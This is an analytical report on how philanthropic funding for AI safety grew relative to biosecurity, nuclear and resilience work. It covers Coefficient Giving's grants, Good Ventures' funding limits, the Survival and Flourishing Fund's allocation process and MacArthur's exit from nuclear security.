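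The request was close to a direct test of grantee supply. Open Philanthropy would have struggled to spend the $40 million if few projects had been worth funding, but its technical safety grants reached $157 million for the year, across more than 200 grants. Some of that money went to projects outside the request, though Coefficient Giving gives the request much of the credit. The average grant was less than $800,000, so most of the growth cannot have come from one or two very large awards.

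Favaloro's earlier search may have found few projects because researchers had little reason to prepare them. If so, the funder's own inactivity partly caused the shortage of projects in 2024. A university group that doesn't know money is available for a topic won't have a budget and hiring plan ready, but a public request that lists the topic gives it a reason to prepare them.

According to Berger, technical safety had been held back by a lack of useful research paradigms, meaning shared ideas about what to study and how to recognise progress. By 2025, better models had supplied some of these, and the bottleneck had become money and talent. The team changed how it approved grants under the request to move faster, and by March 2026 other teams were considering a similar change.

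Growth in the field can't explain most of the increase. Technical staff grew by roughly 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, while technical spending by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) rose 3.4-fold in a single year. Either the field already had good uses for much more money or the funder had become willing to support work it would previously have turned down, and probably both were true. Nobody can say precisely how much the new team, the faster process and the more favourable view of technical research each contributed, because all three arrived within a few months of each other. But without the groups that started between 2022 and 2024, Open Philanthropy would have had fewer than 200 good grants to make.

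Berger also thought there was "maybe a lull in mid-2025" in AI progress, though he joked that timelines seem to get longer in summer and shorter in winter. Spending for the year rose anyway, and in November Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36 million. This is only weak evidence that spending didn't track AI progress month by month. The request for proposals had closed in April, so many of the grants that followed came from applications written before the lull, and a few quiet months were not much reason to abandon a plan that had taken years to get going.

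### From a warning to a billion dollars

In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not increase dramatically that year. Grantmakers could spend their time expanding existing grantees or helping to start new organisations. If the two conflicted, he preferred helping to start new organisations, which take far more work per dollar at first but might be able to use much larger sums in 2027 and 2028.

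Two months later, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that he expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI during 2026. The post also mentions that the funder had closed a request for proposals so that staff could spend more time recruiting founders. By September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Berger's warning, which described a possibility rather than a forecast, had proved wrong within months.

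Emily Oehlsen, who leads the funder's work on global catastrophic risks, gave the reasons in September in a post for Coefficient Giving. She wrote that her timelines had shortened, as had those of many experts, and mentioned rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. All of these are evidence about how soon transformative AI might arrive. But she thought most of the funder's AI work was worth doing even if timelines were long, so shorter timelines mainly made it more urgent.

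She also expected a wave of new donors, and wanted organisations to be ready for them. A group with 30 employees can't grow to 120 as soon as a large donation arrives, because it needs time to hire managers, find an office and decide what the new people will do. Money that lets it start now is therefore worth more than the same amount in two years. This argument applies to other causes too, and Coefficient Giving was also greatly increasing its spending on global health and farm animal welfare in 2026. The argument helps explain why the whole budget grew, but not why AI should receive a larger share.

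Finally, grantees had bigger plans. Coefficient Giving encouraged this by asking its strongest grantees how they could use more money, including for computing power and salaries competitive with those at AI companies. Their requests therefore grew partly because the funder had decided to spend more, and can't fully explain that decision.

The funder also began approving grants much faster. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This took 12 days from their first conversation, whereas a full investigation had typically taken one to three months. Two of Oehlsen's colleagues had led a project that spring to speed up grantmaking.

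Larger grants probably mattered even more. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in the first eight months of 2026. A team with time for 200 grants a year can give away $157 million at the 2025 average of just under $800,000, or $1 billion at an average of $5 million. A $5 million grant may need more scrutiny than an $800,000 one, but it is unlikely to need six times as much. A funder short of staff can therefore still spend far more if it trusts some organisations with very large sums.

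### Building its own supply of grantees

Three grants from 2026 show how far Coefficient Giving can affect what there is to fund.

| Grantee | Work | Grant in 2026 | Earlier support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Rigorous research on alignment, partly done by AI | $160M, of which $52M is conditional | New organisation |
| Redwood Research | Keeping AI under control even if it resists | over $70M for two years | $36M in November 2025 |
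| Epoch AI | Data and forecasts on AI progress | $68M for three years | about $25M from June 2022 to July 2026 |

Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. It is worth up to $160 million, slightly more than the funder spent on all technical safety research in 2025. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is the base and that the rest depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Making the rest conditional is a practical way to deal with uncertainty about how much money the organisation can use.

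The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, but Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown results. Some of the grant will fund a small regranting budget for other researchers, so a single decision in 2026 may lead to more grantees later.

Resolution is growing now because, based on recent evidence, it thinks AI systems can finally make real progress on theoretical research. An organisation could then buy computing power to do some work that would otherwise need more mathematicians. If that is right, better AI lets organisations use more funding well even when the number of qualified people stays the same. A team of 20 that once needed only salaries and laptops might now have a good use for several times as much money.

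Epoch AI's grant came from the staff who fund AI governance and policy, not from the technical safety team, but it reflects the same willingness to expand an existing grantee. Epoch AI's *Funders* records eight grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and July 2026, totaling about $25 million, or roughly $6 million a year. A $22.7 million grant followed in October 2026, presumably the first year's payment, since it is almost exactly a third of $68 million. Annual income from Coefficient Giving has nearly quadrupled, and Epoch AI plans to roughly triple its capacity.

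Oehlsen presented the grants to Redwood and Epoch AI as cases in which her staff had encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans. Jake Mendel, one of the two grantmakers who recommended the Redwood grant, had already described this part of the job in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). He wrote that he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, for instance by pitching research topics to promising people or steering applicants towards more ambitious projects. He disputed the idea that grantmakers mainly sort through applications.

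Earlier grants also helped train the researchers these organisations now want to hire. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The supply of researchers in 2025 was a reason to spend more, but it was partly the result of a grant Open Philanthropy made six years earlier, when the evidence was much weaker.

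The supply of grantees still mattered. Progress in AI drew many people into the field who had never received a grant, and funders can't create good founders just by offering money. Muehlhauser called founders another bottleneck, though he thought grantmakers could find more by spending more time looking, often outside their own networks.

Open Philanthropy's size makes its choices unusually important for everyone else. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues for judging funding concentration partly by how much grantees rely on a funder, and notes that almost every other AI safety funder gives less than a tenth as much as Open Philanthropy. An organisation is therefore likely to ask for $20 million only if it thinks Open Philanthropy would consider a grant that large. One that has always asked for $5 million may have done so because it never expected to get more.

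### How much staff time explains

Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main obstacle in September 2026. Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that the funder routinely hired fewer people than planned, and that when a strong candidate declined an offer, the position often stayed empty. Berger pointed out that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies, which they thought would do about as much good as grantmaking.

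Delays can also prevent grants altogether. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. Seed funding let them start an organisation, and she thinks they would probably not have done so if the decision had taken longer. Other major funders also told 80,000 Hours that staff capacity limits their giving. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and much of its evidence comes from that funder's staff, so its support for Muehlhauser's account is not fully independent.

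Some commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted that the world needed many more grantmakers. One estimated that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 worked at companies or in government and needed no grants, and many grants were renewals. The commenter thought one grantmaker could handle more than 28 people.

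A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio measured the wrong thing. The grantmaker argued that much of the work is bringing new people into the field, so the relevant number is how many people could work on AI safety with funding. The commenter was not convinced, because some people could count almost everyone as a potential AI safety worker. The disagreement depends on how many of those people would do useful work, and nobody in the exchange offered a way to estimate that.

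Another commenter asked why the funder didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. Someone replied that AI safety funders were already doing so compared with a year earlier. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety and expects to give $1 billion in 2026, or about $14 million per person. It estimates that the OpenAI Foundation has two and is expected to give $250 million, or $125 million per person. These figures are rough, and not all of the 70 are grantmakers. But a funder with few staff can give away a lot if it makes large grants with less investigation of each one, or passes money to others who will investigate.

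The shortage of staff is therefore real, but how severe it is depends on what the funder wants its staff to do. Cotra wanted to understand the research in depth, and Muehlhauser's team wanted to find founders for organisations that didn't exist yet. Both take much more time per dollar than renewing a grant. They may also lead to better grants, in which case it could be reasonable to leave some money unspent for a year. The severity also depends on hiring standards. Muehlhauser said people straight out of university had become productive grantmakers on his team, but that it could take on only so many without more experienced managers.

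Limited staff time also explains the timing of the spending better than the choice of AI, since a shortage of grantmakers can delay spending on a cause the funder already cares about but can't make the funder care about it. In October 2023 Cotra wrote that all of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk teams, including biosecurity, were short of capacity, and that the AI teams were especially stretched. If so, the shortage would have kept AI's share below the level Open Philanthropy wanted.

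Low spending on technical safety research probably had only a modest effect on AI's share of funding. If Open Philanthropy had given this research $157 million in 2024 instead of $46 million, and had changed nothing else, its AI total would have been $279 million, and AI's share of AI and biosecurity funding would have been about 90% instead of 85%. AI already received most of the money, even with technical safety at a fraction of what Berger later thought it should have been, because Open Philanthropy was also funding AI security and fieldbuilding.

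## What the donors wanted: Good Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Good Ventures funds almost every grant that Open Philanthropy's staff formally recommend, so it is usually hard to tell the donors' views from the staff's. The difference became visible in 2024, when Good Ventures told the staff that it would no longer fund work in several areas.

### The 2024 withdrawal

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It closed no whole programme, but by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?* puts its 2023 payments on Open Philanthropy's recommendations at $575 million. At that rate, those sub-causes accounted for less than about $29 million a year.

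Good Ventures did not publish a list of these areas. Berger's one example of a possible new area it had declined to fund was research on whether digital minds could have interests that matter morally. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger's forum post announcing the news, also listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. According to a reply in the same discussion, the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, and some of the abandoned work was related to AI.

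The withdrawal therefore had little direct effect on AI's share. It removed a small amount of funding from several programmes, including AI, and did not move money between them. AI's share hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

### Moskovitz's reasons

According to the announcement, rapid expansion had stretched Good Ventures' leaders too thin. Good Ventures has no full-time staff, so Tuna and Moskovitz provided much of the leadership time themselves. They wanted fewer strategies, and ones they felt more convinced by.

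Moskovitz wrote in the comments on Berger's post that he considered energy, attention and political influence scarcer than money. Insect welfare, for example, cost little, but after long thought he still wasn't convinced it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to leave it to a donor who felt strongly about it.

Moskovitz also thought people would hold him responsible for whatever his money led to, even indirectly. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney, though the grant was for unrelated work. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him anyway, and a public clarification helped only a little. This made him doubt that letting an independent fund choose the grants would avoid such problems.

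His comments support a broader explanation than the worry about bad publicity that many readers took to be his only reason. He had at first agreed with a comment that mentioned reputation along with other costs, but he withdrew the remark because readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with. In other comments, he said he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust new ones by default, and that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either. He had first tried to exclude individual grants, but he ruled out whole categories because he could not predict well enough which grants he would later regret.

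One category was much of the work associated with the rationality community, a loose intellectual movement that overlaps heavily with AI safety. Moskovitz objected to the community's norm of judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions, which he thought made room for people he did not want to support. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if supporting it would do more good than harm on average. He was therefore not deciding what to fund solely by how much good an additional dollar would do.

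Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the rationality forum LessWrong. He argued that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods and associations even when people used them to pursue Good Ventures' goals. He said his organisation worked on AI safety and had influenced thousands of people in the field, but that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend it to Good Ventures. Moskovitz accepted that his exclusions were broad, and thought they needed to be.

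His comments also suggest that the donors wanted to concentrate on AI. He wrote that AI safety deserved more of Good Ventures' attention in this period, and that he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety". But he wrote this when AI's share was already around 85%, so it can't explain the earlier rise. The same couple had also supplied most of the money since 2015, so their views can explain the rise only if those views changed or the couple gradually became more willing to act on them.

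### What the staff could still recommend

A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it considered most effective. Berger replied that its staff had never been free to fund whatever they liked, but would now be somewhat more constrained. He confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy when weighing the costs and benefits of this decision.

The two groups may have agreed in some areas. One anonymous commenter said they had heard from people in contact with Open Philanthropy's leaders that some of those leaders also didn't want to support the abandoned work. This is hearsay, but if it is right, the withdrawal was partly a disagreement within Open Philanthropy.

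The donors' limits may have excluded some much more cost-effective grants. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It attributed this partly to good opportunities that Good Ventures did not want to fund, and partly to the benefits of having several donors. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors at the time, so it had reason to emphasise these advantages.

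Good Ventures had partly changed its mind by then. Berger reported that it was open to supporting work on digital minds again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. It would judge most of the newly permitted areas case by case. He didn't consider this a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy could increasingly send such proposals to other donors.

### The dispute over right-of-centre policy groups

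Right-of-centre groups matter to AI policy because Republicans hold much of the power to pass or block US laws. In late 2024 Muehlhauser wrote a post to correct what he considered misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's AI grants. A commenter noticed that he did not say whether Good Ventures would pay for right-of-centre work.

Muehlhauser answered that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said the exclusion had fuzzy limits but was much narrower than an aversion to anything slightly right of centre. Good Ventures already supported many people who worked with Republicans, and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre groups to other donors. He thought millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available for such work, but his team had searched for years and found only a few opportunities that met its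 standard.

A critic replied that the donor's limits had helped cause that shortage. Someone deciding whether to start a conservative AI policy group would know that the field's largest donor might refuse to support it. A referral to another donor was worth less than a recommendation to Good Ventures, because other donors turned down many more proposals. The critic also thought that Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had left its staff out of touch with most of the people who could do this work well. Muehlhauser invited the critic to send any such people to his team.

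They also disagreed about how much Good Ventures' limits mattered. The critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser said this was wrong, especially for his own team. Other donors supplied roughly 15% of Open Philanthropy's money in 2024, which makes 95% look too high. However, the critic had tried to leave out grants that other donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice, and excluding those would put Good Ventures' share above 85%.

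Grant records do little to settle the main question. Suppose ten people would have started good conservative policy groups but gave up because they expected Good Ventures to refuse them funding. The records would show no grants to them, but they would look the same if those people had never existed, as Muehlhauser's explanation implies. The public database, which generally omits other donors' grants, could also miss some of the successes Muehlhauser described. Even a complete list of rejected proposals would not show whether staff rejected them because they were weak or because they were hard to place with a donor.

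The wider range of grants that Good Ventures began to consider in October 2025 is a better test. If its earlier limits put founders off, more strong proposals should appear within a few years. In technical safety, Favaloro's team found few excellent projects, then made more than 200 grants in the year it publicly invited applications, which supports the critic's argument that founders respond to the prospect of money. But more conservatives may take an interest in AI policy anyway as the technology advances, so an increase in proposals would not prove the critic right.

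Good Ventures may also have good strategic reasons to stay out. Coefficient Giving pointed out that a conservative group can have more influence if its donors are recognisably conservative. A refusal from Good Ventures could therefore help such a group politically while making it harder for the group to pay salaries.

### Money that comes with restrictions

In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy explained that more of its money came from partners devoted to particular causes, each with their own preferences and limits. By 2025, the division of its grants between causes was therefore a less reliable guide to what its leaders would recommend if they were free to choose.

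The Lead Exposure Action Fund, for example, raised $104 million from Good Ventures, the Gates Foundation and others to fight lead poisoning over four years. None of that money could go to AI, so Open Philanthropy's staff would not have been deciding against AI when they spent it on lead, even though the spending lowered AI's share of everything they directed. By October 2025 the organisation was also advising more than 20 donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security, and their money may likewise have been unavailable for biosecurity.

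### How SFF combines judgments

Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) describes SFF as a website that organises donations, not a grantmaker. The donor, usually Tallinn, makes the grants.

A recommender in an earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, described the process. Tallinn chose candidates who would bring a variety of views, then selected the final group partly at random. The recommenders began by declaring conflicts of interest. They could answer questions about an organization with which they had a conflict, but could not direct money to it.

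For every applicant, each recommender then entered the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those points. One option, called "hold", meant returning money to the donor. The recommenders met several times to discuss the applicants they disagreed about most, and revised their curves until a deadline. The software then went through the recommenders in turn, each time allocating $1,000 to the applicant that would benefit most from it according to that recommender's curves, until the money ran out.

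Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between two groups. The first dollar to an AI group is worth 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The first dollar to a biosecurity group is worth 8 points, and the value falls the same way to zero at $200,000. The software gives the AI group about $215,000 and the biosecurity group about $85,000, because at those amounts the next dollar is worth about 4.6 points to either one. If the biosecurity group could show that it had good uses for $400,000 too, its grant would rise to about $122,000. Applicants therefore have a reason to present ambitious budgets.

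The software allocates money for each recommender in turn, so one enthusiastic recommender can get an applicant funded even if the others give it nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2024 SFF added a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, but it directs only a small part of the money.

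The conflict rule may also help explain why recommenders assigned MIRI such different sums in 2025. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. If the earlier rule still applied, neither could have directed money to it, which would have lowered the Main Track's figure. The gap between the Main and Freedom Tracks is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems.

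Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, so he has a large influence on the result. The table compares the amounts each group directed in 2024 and 2025.

| Recommenders | 2024 | SFF's estimate before the 2025 round | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $11.8M | $6M–12M | $15.0M |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $3.3M | $2M–4M | $14.0M |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2.3M | $2M–4M | $1.8M |
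| Simulated average | $1.7M | None given | $3.6M |

The Freedom Track directed at least three times as much money as SFF had expected in 2025, while the Fairness Track directed less than expected. Tallinn's opinion of the tracks' recommendations probably explains part of this. SFF's new matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors also give, may also have contributed, because the software favoured applicants who accepted them.

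His choice of whom to trust also affected how much went to AI. SecureBio and SecureDNA, the two largest biosecurity grantees, received about 15% of the money the Main Track directed but less than 1% of the Freedom Track's, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. If the Freedom Track had given them the same proportion as the Main Track, their share of the round would have risen from under 7% to about 12%. This is probably an upper limit, since the Freedom Track may have given them little partly because the Main Track was already funding them. Even so, most of the round would have gone to AI.

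### Tallinn's stated priorities

Tallinn has tried to make his intentions public. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he introduced a page that explained his policies and committed him to a concrete level of giving from 2020 to 2024. He published an overview of his philanthropy for each of those years. SFF directs applicants to his priorities, as *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) did for an $8–12 million round that he and Jed McCaleb funded. These priorities guide SFF's recommenders, who sometimes support work outside them, according to an SFF explanation reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI.

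Tallinn's interests have always extended beyond AI. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021) he also discussed synthetic biology and risks that nobody has yet identified. The recommender from the earlier round recalled that the stated goal was long-term survival and flourishing, as Tallinn and the other funders would understand it. That goal left the recommenders plenty of room to choose causes.

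For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. SFF planned $2–4 million for each, out of a total of $20–40 million, so these rounds would get about 30% of the money. If AI received 86% of the main round, as in 2025, and nothing from the others, its share of the total would fall to about 60%. The drop would come from SFF deciding in advance how to divide the money, not from a new judgment about the danger of AI.

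### Why grantees moved into AI

The outside analyst who put AI's share of SFF's 2025 round at 86% had the impression that the fund used to support a wider range of work, including reducing the risk of nuclear war, preparing for many kinds of disaster, and comparing causes. The analyst thought AI was already the largest cause then, but did not receive most of the money. The analyst had not examined the earlier rounds in the same detail, but had seen many earlier grantees move into AI.

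Applicants had a financial reason to move toward better-funded causes. The recommender from the earlier round advised them to fit into an existing cause area and explain their impact clearly. A recommender's first question about an application was roughly which cause it belonged to and whether the recommender cared about that cause. A group that could plausibly work on either AI or nuclear risk would have noticed which was attracting more money.

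But money wasn't scarce in that earlier round. Every recommender would have returned a substantial part of the budget if they had controlled all of it, because they knew of too few good places to spend it. Competent groups outside AI could get grants then without changing their work. They would have had a stronger incentive to move into AI once grants for other causes became harder to find.

Progress in AI was also a good reason for grantees to change direction. Suppose a group has spent years studying how a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If armies begin using AI to interpret radar data, the group can study AI without abandoning its original concern. Someone sorting grantees by recent work might still count it as having moved from nuclear risk to AI.

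Many grantees changed direction after AI had come to dominate longtermist funding. They may have been responding to the funding, but AI models had also become much more capable by then, so the timing fits both explanations. A better test would compare groups that depended on longtermist funders with similar groups that had secure income from elsewhere. If only the dependent groups changed direction, funding would be the more likely reason.

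SFF's grants show that groups did not always have to move to grow. SecureBio and SecureDNA together received $382,000 in 2024 and $2.25 million in 2025. But recommendations for ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters, fell from $113,000 to $30,000. Both changes are hard to interpret because SFF had different recommenders in the two years and an applicant's need for money can change.

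If grantees did change their work to attract funding, the supply explanation is somewhat weaker. A funder might find more AI groups to support in 2025 partly because its own funding choices in 2023 had led other groups to switch to AI work.

### Similar shares, different grantees

In 2025, AI received 84% of Coefficient Giving's combined AI and biosecurity funding and 92% of SFF's, even though the two funders make decisions very differently. This makes it less likely that the opinions of a few Coefficient Giving staff explain AI's share. Both funders could see the same progress in AI, and both chose from many of the same organisations.

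They also drew on the same social circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. SFF has no formal connection with effective altruism, but the recommender from the earlier round thought that effective altruist reputations and relationships had strongly influenced the grants. Most of the money in that round went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding. In 2024 SFF's recommenders included Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

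However, funders in this circle did not always favour AI over biosecurity. Beckstead came from Open Philanthropy, but his FTX Future Fund gave more to biosecurity than to AI in the first half of 2022. Six months is a short period, but its grants suggest that evidence or the supply of grantees also mattered in the following years.

The donors' views are easier to see in which AI organisations they chose to fund. Good Ventures' limits on what it would fund excluded Lightcone Infrastructure, while SFF recommended $513,500 for Lightcone in 2024 and $1.31 million in 2025. People could agree that AI deserved most of the money and still disagree about whether to fund Lightcone.

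### Tallinn's investments in AI companies

Tallinn has also invested in companies that develop advanced AI. He was an investor in and director of DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn* reports that he led Anthropic's first large funding round and is an observer on its board. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023) lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, for which SFF recommended $1.15 million in 2024.

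SFF's documented rule on conflicts of interest limits recommenders' ability to fund their own organisations, but it does not prevent a donor's interests from affecting the choice of recommenders or the final adjustments. Publishing the donor's priorities and the resulting grants at least lets outsiders look for signs of bias.

One of SFF's larger recommendations in 2025 was $1.6 million for MIRI, whose leaders want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. That would be a strange choice for a donor trying to protect an investment in Anthropic. Such a donor might benefit from grants that improve the company's reputation or discourage strict regulation. The MIRI recommendation can't rule out bias in other grants, though.

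Gains on donors' AI investments could also raise AI's share of funding without influencing anyone's judgment. Suppose two donors each give $100 million a year, one with 90% going to AI and the other with 50%. AI receives 70% of the total. If the first donor's AI investments rise in value and that donor doubles their giving, while both donors keep the same split, AI's share rises to about 77%.

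## What happened to funding for nuclear, biological and other catastrophic risks

AI's share can rise because AI receives new money or because other causes lose theirs. Suppose a funder with $100 million thinks AI and all other risks combined are equally worth funding, and splits the money evenly between them. If AI work then becomes twice as valuable and the budget stays the same, the funder in the toy model gives about $67 million to AI and $33 million to the other risks. If the budget also grows to $150 million, AI still gets two thirds, which is now $100 million, and the other risks keep their $50 million.

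Changes in funding for nuclear, biological and other catastrophic risks can show whether AI's growth took money from those areas. Explaining why the funder came to value AI more also requires checking whether the risks, organisations and staff in each area changed along with the money.

### A level total and shrinking organisations

In a November 2025 breakdown, Open Philanthropy's AI funding grew while its funding for other catastrophic risks stayed roughly level. The compiler thought the AI money was either new or came from causes outside longtermism. A commenter found steady funding for the other risks hard to reconcile with the state of well-known organisations, and asked where the money was going. The food-resilience group ALLFED had made deep cuts, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, had also shrunk.

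The compiler replied that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy and left out SFF and EA Funds. This removes the contradiction in ALLFED's case, because even ALLFED's closure would not have changed Open Philanthropy's total. Denkenberger writes in *ALLFED emergency appeal* that SFF had provided most of the organisation's money for years and that Open Philanthropy had never given it a grant.

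The steady total also consisted mostly of biosecurity funding. The compiler's main charts counted only AI, biosecurity and related science as Open Philanthropy's longtermist work, and the breakdown added a few smaller categories. The total is therefore very weak evidence about funding for work on nuclear weapons or food supplies.

### ALLFED and the general funds

At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that SFF would give it far less than expected because SFF was shifting its priorities towards AI safety. In 2025, ALLFED asked the public for $800,000 to avoid cutting its budget by half. SFF gave ALLFED less even though its total recommendations grew from about $19 million in 2024 to $34 million in 2025.

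This is the clearest case of AI displacing another cause. ALLFED had the same mission as before, had submitted 16 academic papers in 2024 and said that several projects were ready to expand. Its co-founder, Denkenberger, was asking for money, so he had an incentive to describe the work favourably. But he agreed that AI safety should receive more money in total than resilience, and thought only that an extra dollar for resilience would do about as much good as one for AI safety.

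ALLFED also asked Open Philanthropy for funding. Several teams there discussed the appeal and decided that it didn't fit, but gave no direct reason. They may have thought the work was weak, or there may have been no grantmaker responsible for resilience because it didn't belong to any one programme, but the public record doesn't show which.

By 2025 SFF was funding very little work on catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives a minimum of $30,000 for this work, counting only organisations that clearly specialise in it. ALLFED received exactly that amount, so it may have been the only such organisation among the 89 in the round.

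The only evidence about the two research centres is the commenter's remark that they had become smaller. Without their budgets, it is unclear whether they lost longtermist grants, lost university or government money, or had trouble replacing staff.

Two funds that supported work on a mixture of catastrophic risks announced their closure in 2026. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers had decided to step back. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that they closed it because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. The closure did not reflect a change in their views on AI. EA Funds then gave the replacement fund a narrower remit, citing fewer opportunities in biosecurity and nuclear work and limited expertise among its staff. The change of personnel therefore helped raise AI's share of funding without any new finding about AI.

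Both funds granted small sums. The Long-Term Future Fund granted about $2.2 million to work outside AI in 2023. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* had granted a little over $3.5 million since August 2022, some of it for AI. More than 2,000 people had donated to the Longview fund.

Those donors now have fewer vetted options. Giving What We Can had relied on these two funds since 2023 to spend donations meant for catastrophic risks in general. It approached eight evaluators to find replacements, but only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was ready to be assessed, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Giving What We Can plans further assessments in early 2027.

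### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

Nuclear work lost far more money, and AI doesn't seem to have been the reason. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American foundation with no particular tie to longtermism, put $100 million into the field between 2015 and 2020. The programme was one of its "Big Bets", which have a fixed end date, and mainly aimed to stop the production of material that countries could use in nuclear weapons. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that outside evaluators in 2020 credited grantees with reducing the danger, but saw no clear path to the programme's goals, which included an international agreement on such material by 2030.

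At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the nuclear field. It spent a final $30 million to reduce the effect of its exit and scheduled the last payments for the end of 2023, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

People in the field disagree about why MacArthur left altogether instead of choosing a more realistic goal. Some experts thought it had achieved too little for the large amount it spent. Someone familiar with the evaluation objected that this criticism applied only to the work on weapons material, and believed that internal politics and changing priorities had driven the wider exit. MacArthur was also winding down three other large programmes within a few years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, so a decision specific to nuclear risk seems somewhat less likely.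 None of these explanations involves AI.

The foundation had been giving about $15 million a year, out of roughly $47 million from all private donors, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). Other counts put its share closer to half.

Foundations had been leaving the field for decades, starting before longtermist funding existed. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and 25 in 1994. The Cold War had ended, some funders thought arms control had stalled, and attention was moving to terrorism and civil wars.

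### Why longtermist funders did not fill the gap

For about a year, Longview looked likely to fill most of the gap in nuclear funding. It started a nuclear programme in December 2021 and planned initial grants of up to $10 million, according to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade. Toma expected Longview to give about $10 million a year, which would have left a gap of only $5 million.

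Most of that money was supposed to come from the FTX Future Fund. After FTX went bankrupt, Longview had only around $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023, according to *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* (Todd, 2024). The gap was therefore closer to $15 million than $5 million.

This is close to a natural experiment. Between mid-2022 and early 2023, nuclear war did not become less likely, Robichaud was still there to find and assess grants, and the experienced organisations that MacArthur had supported still needed money. But the donor disappeared for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, and most of the planned funding disappeared too.

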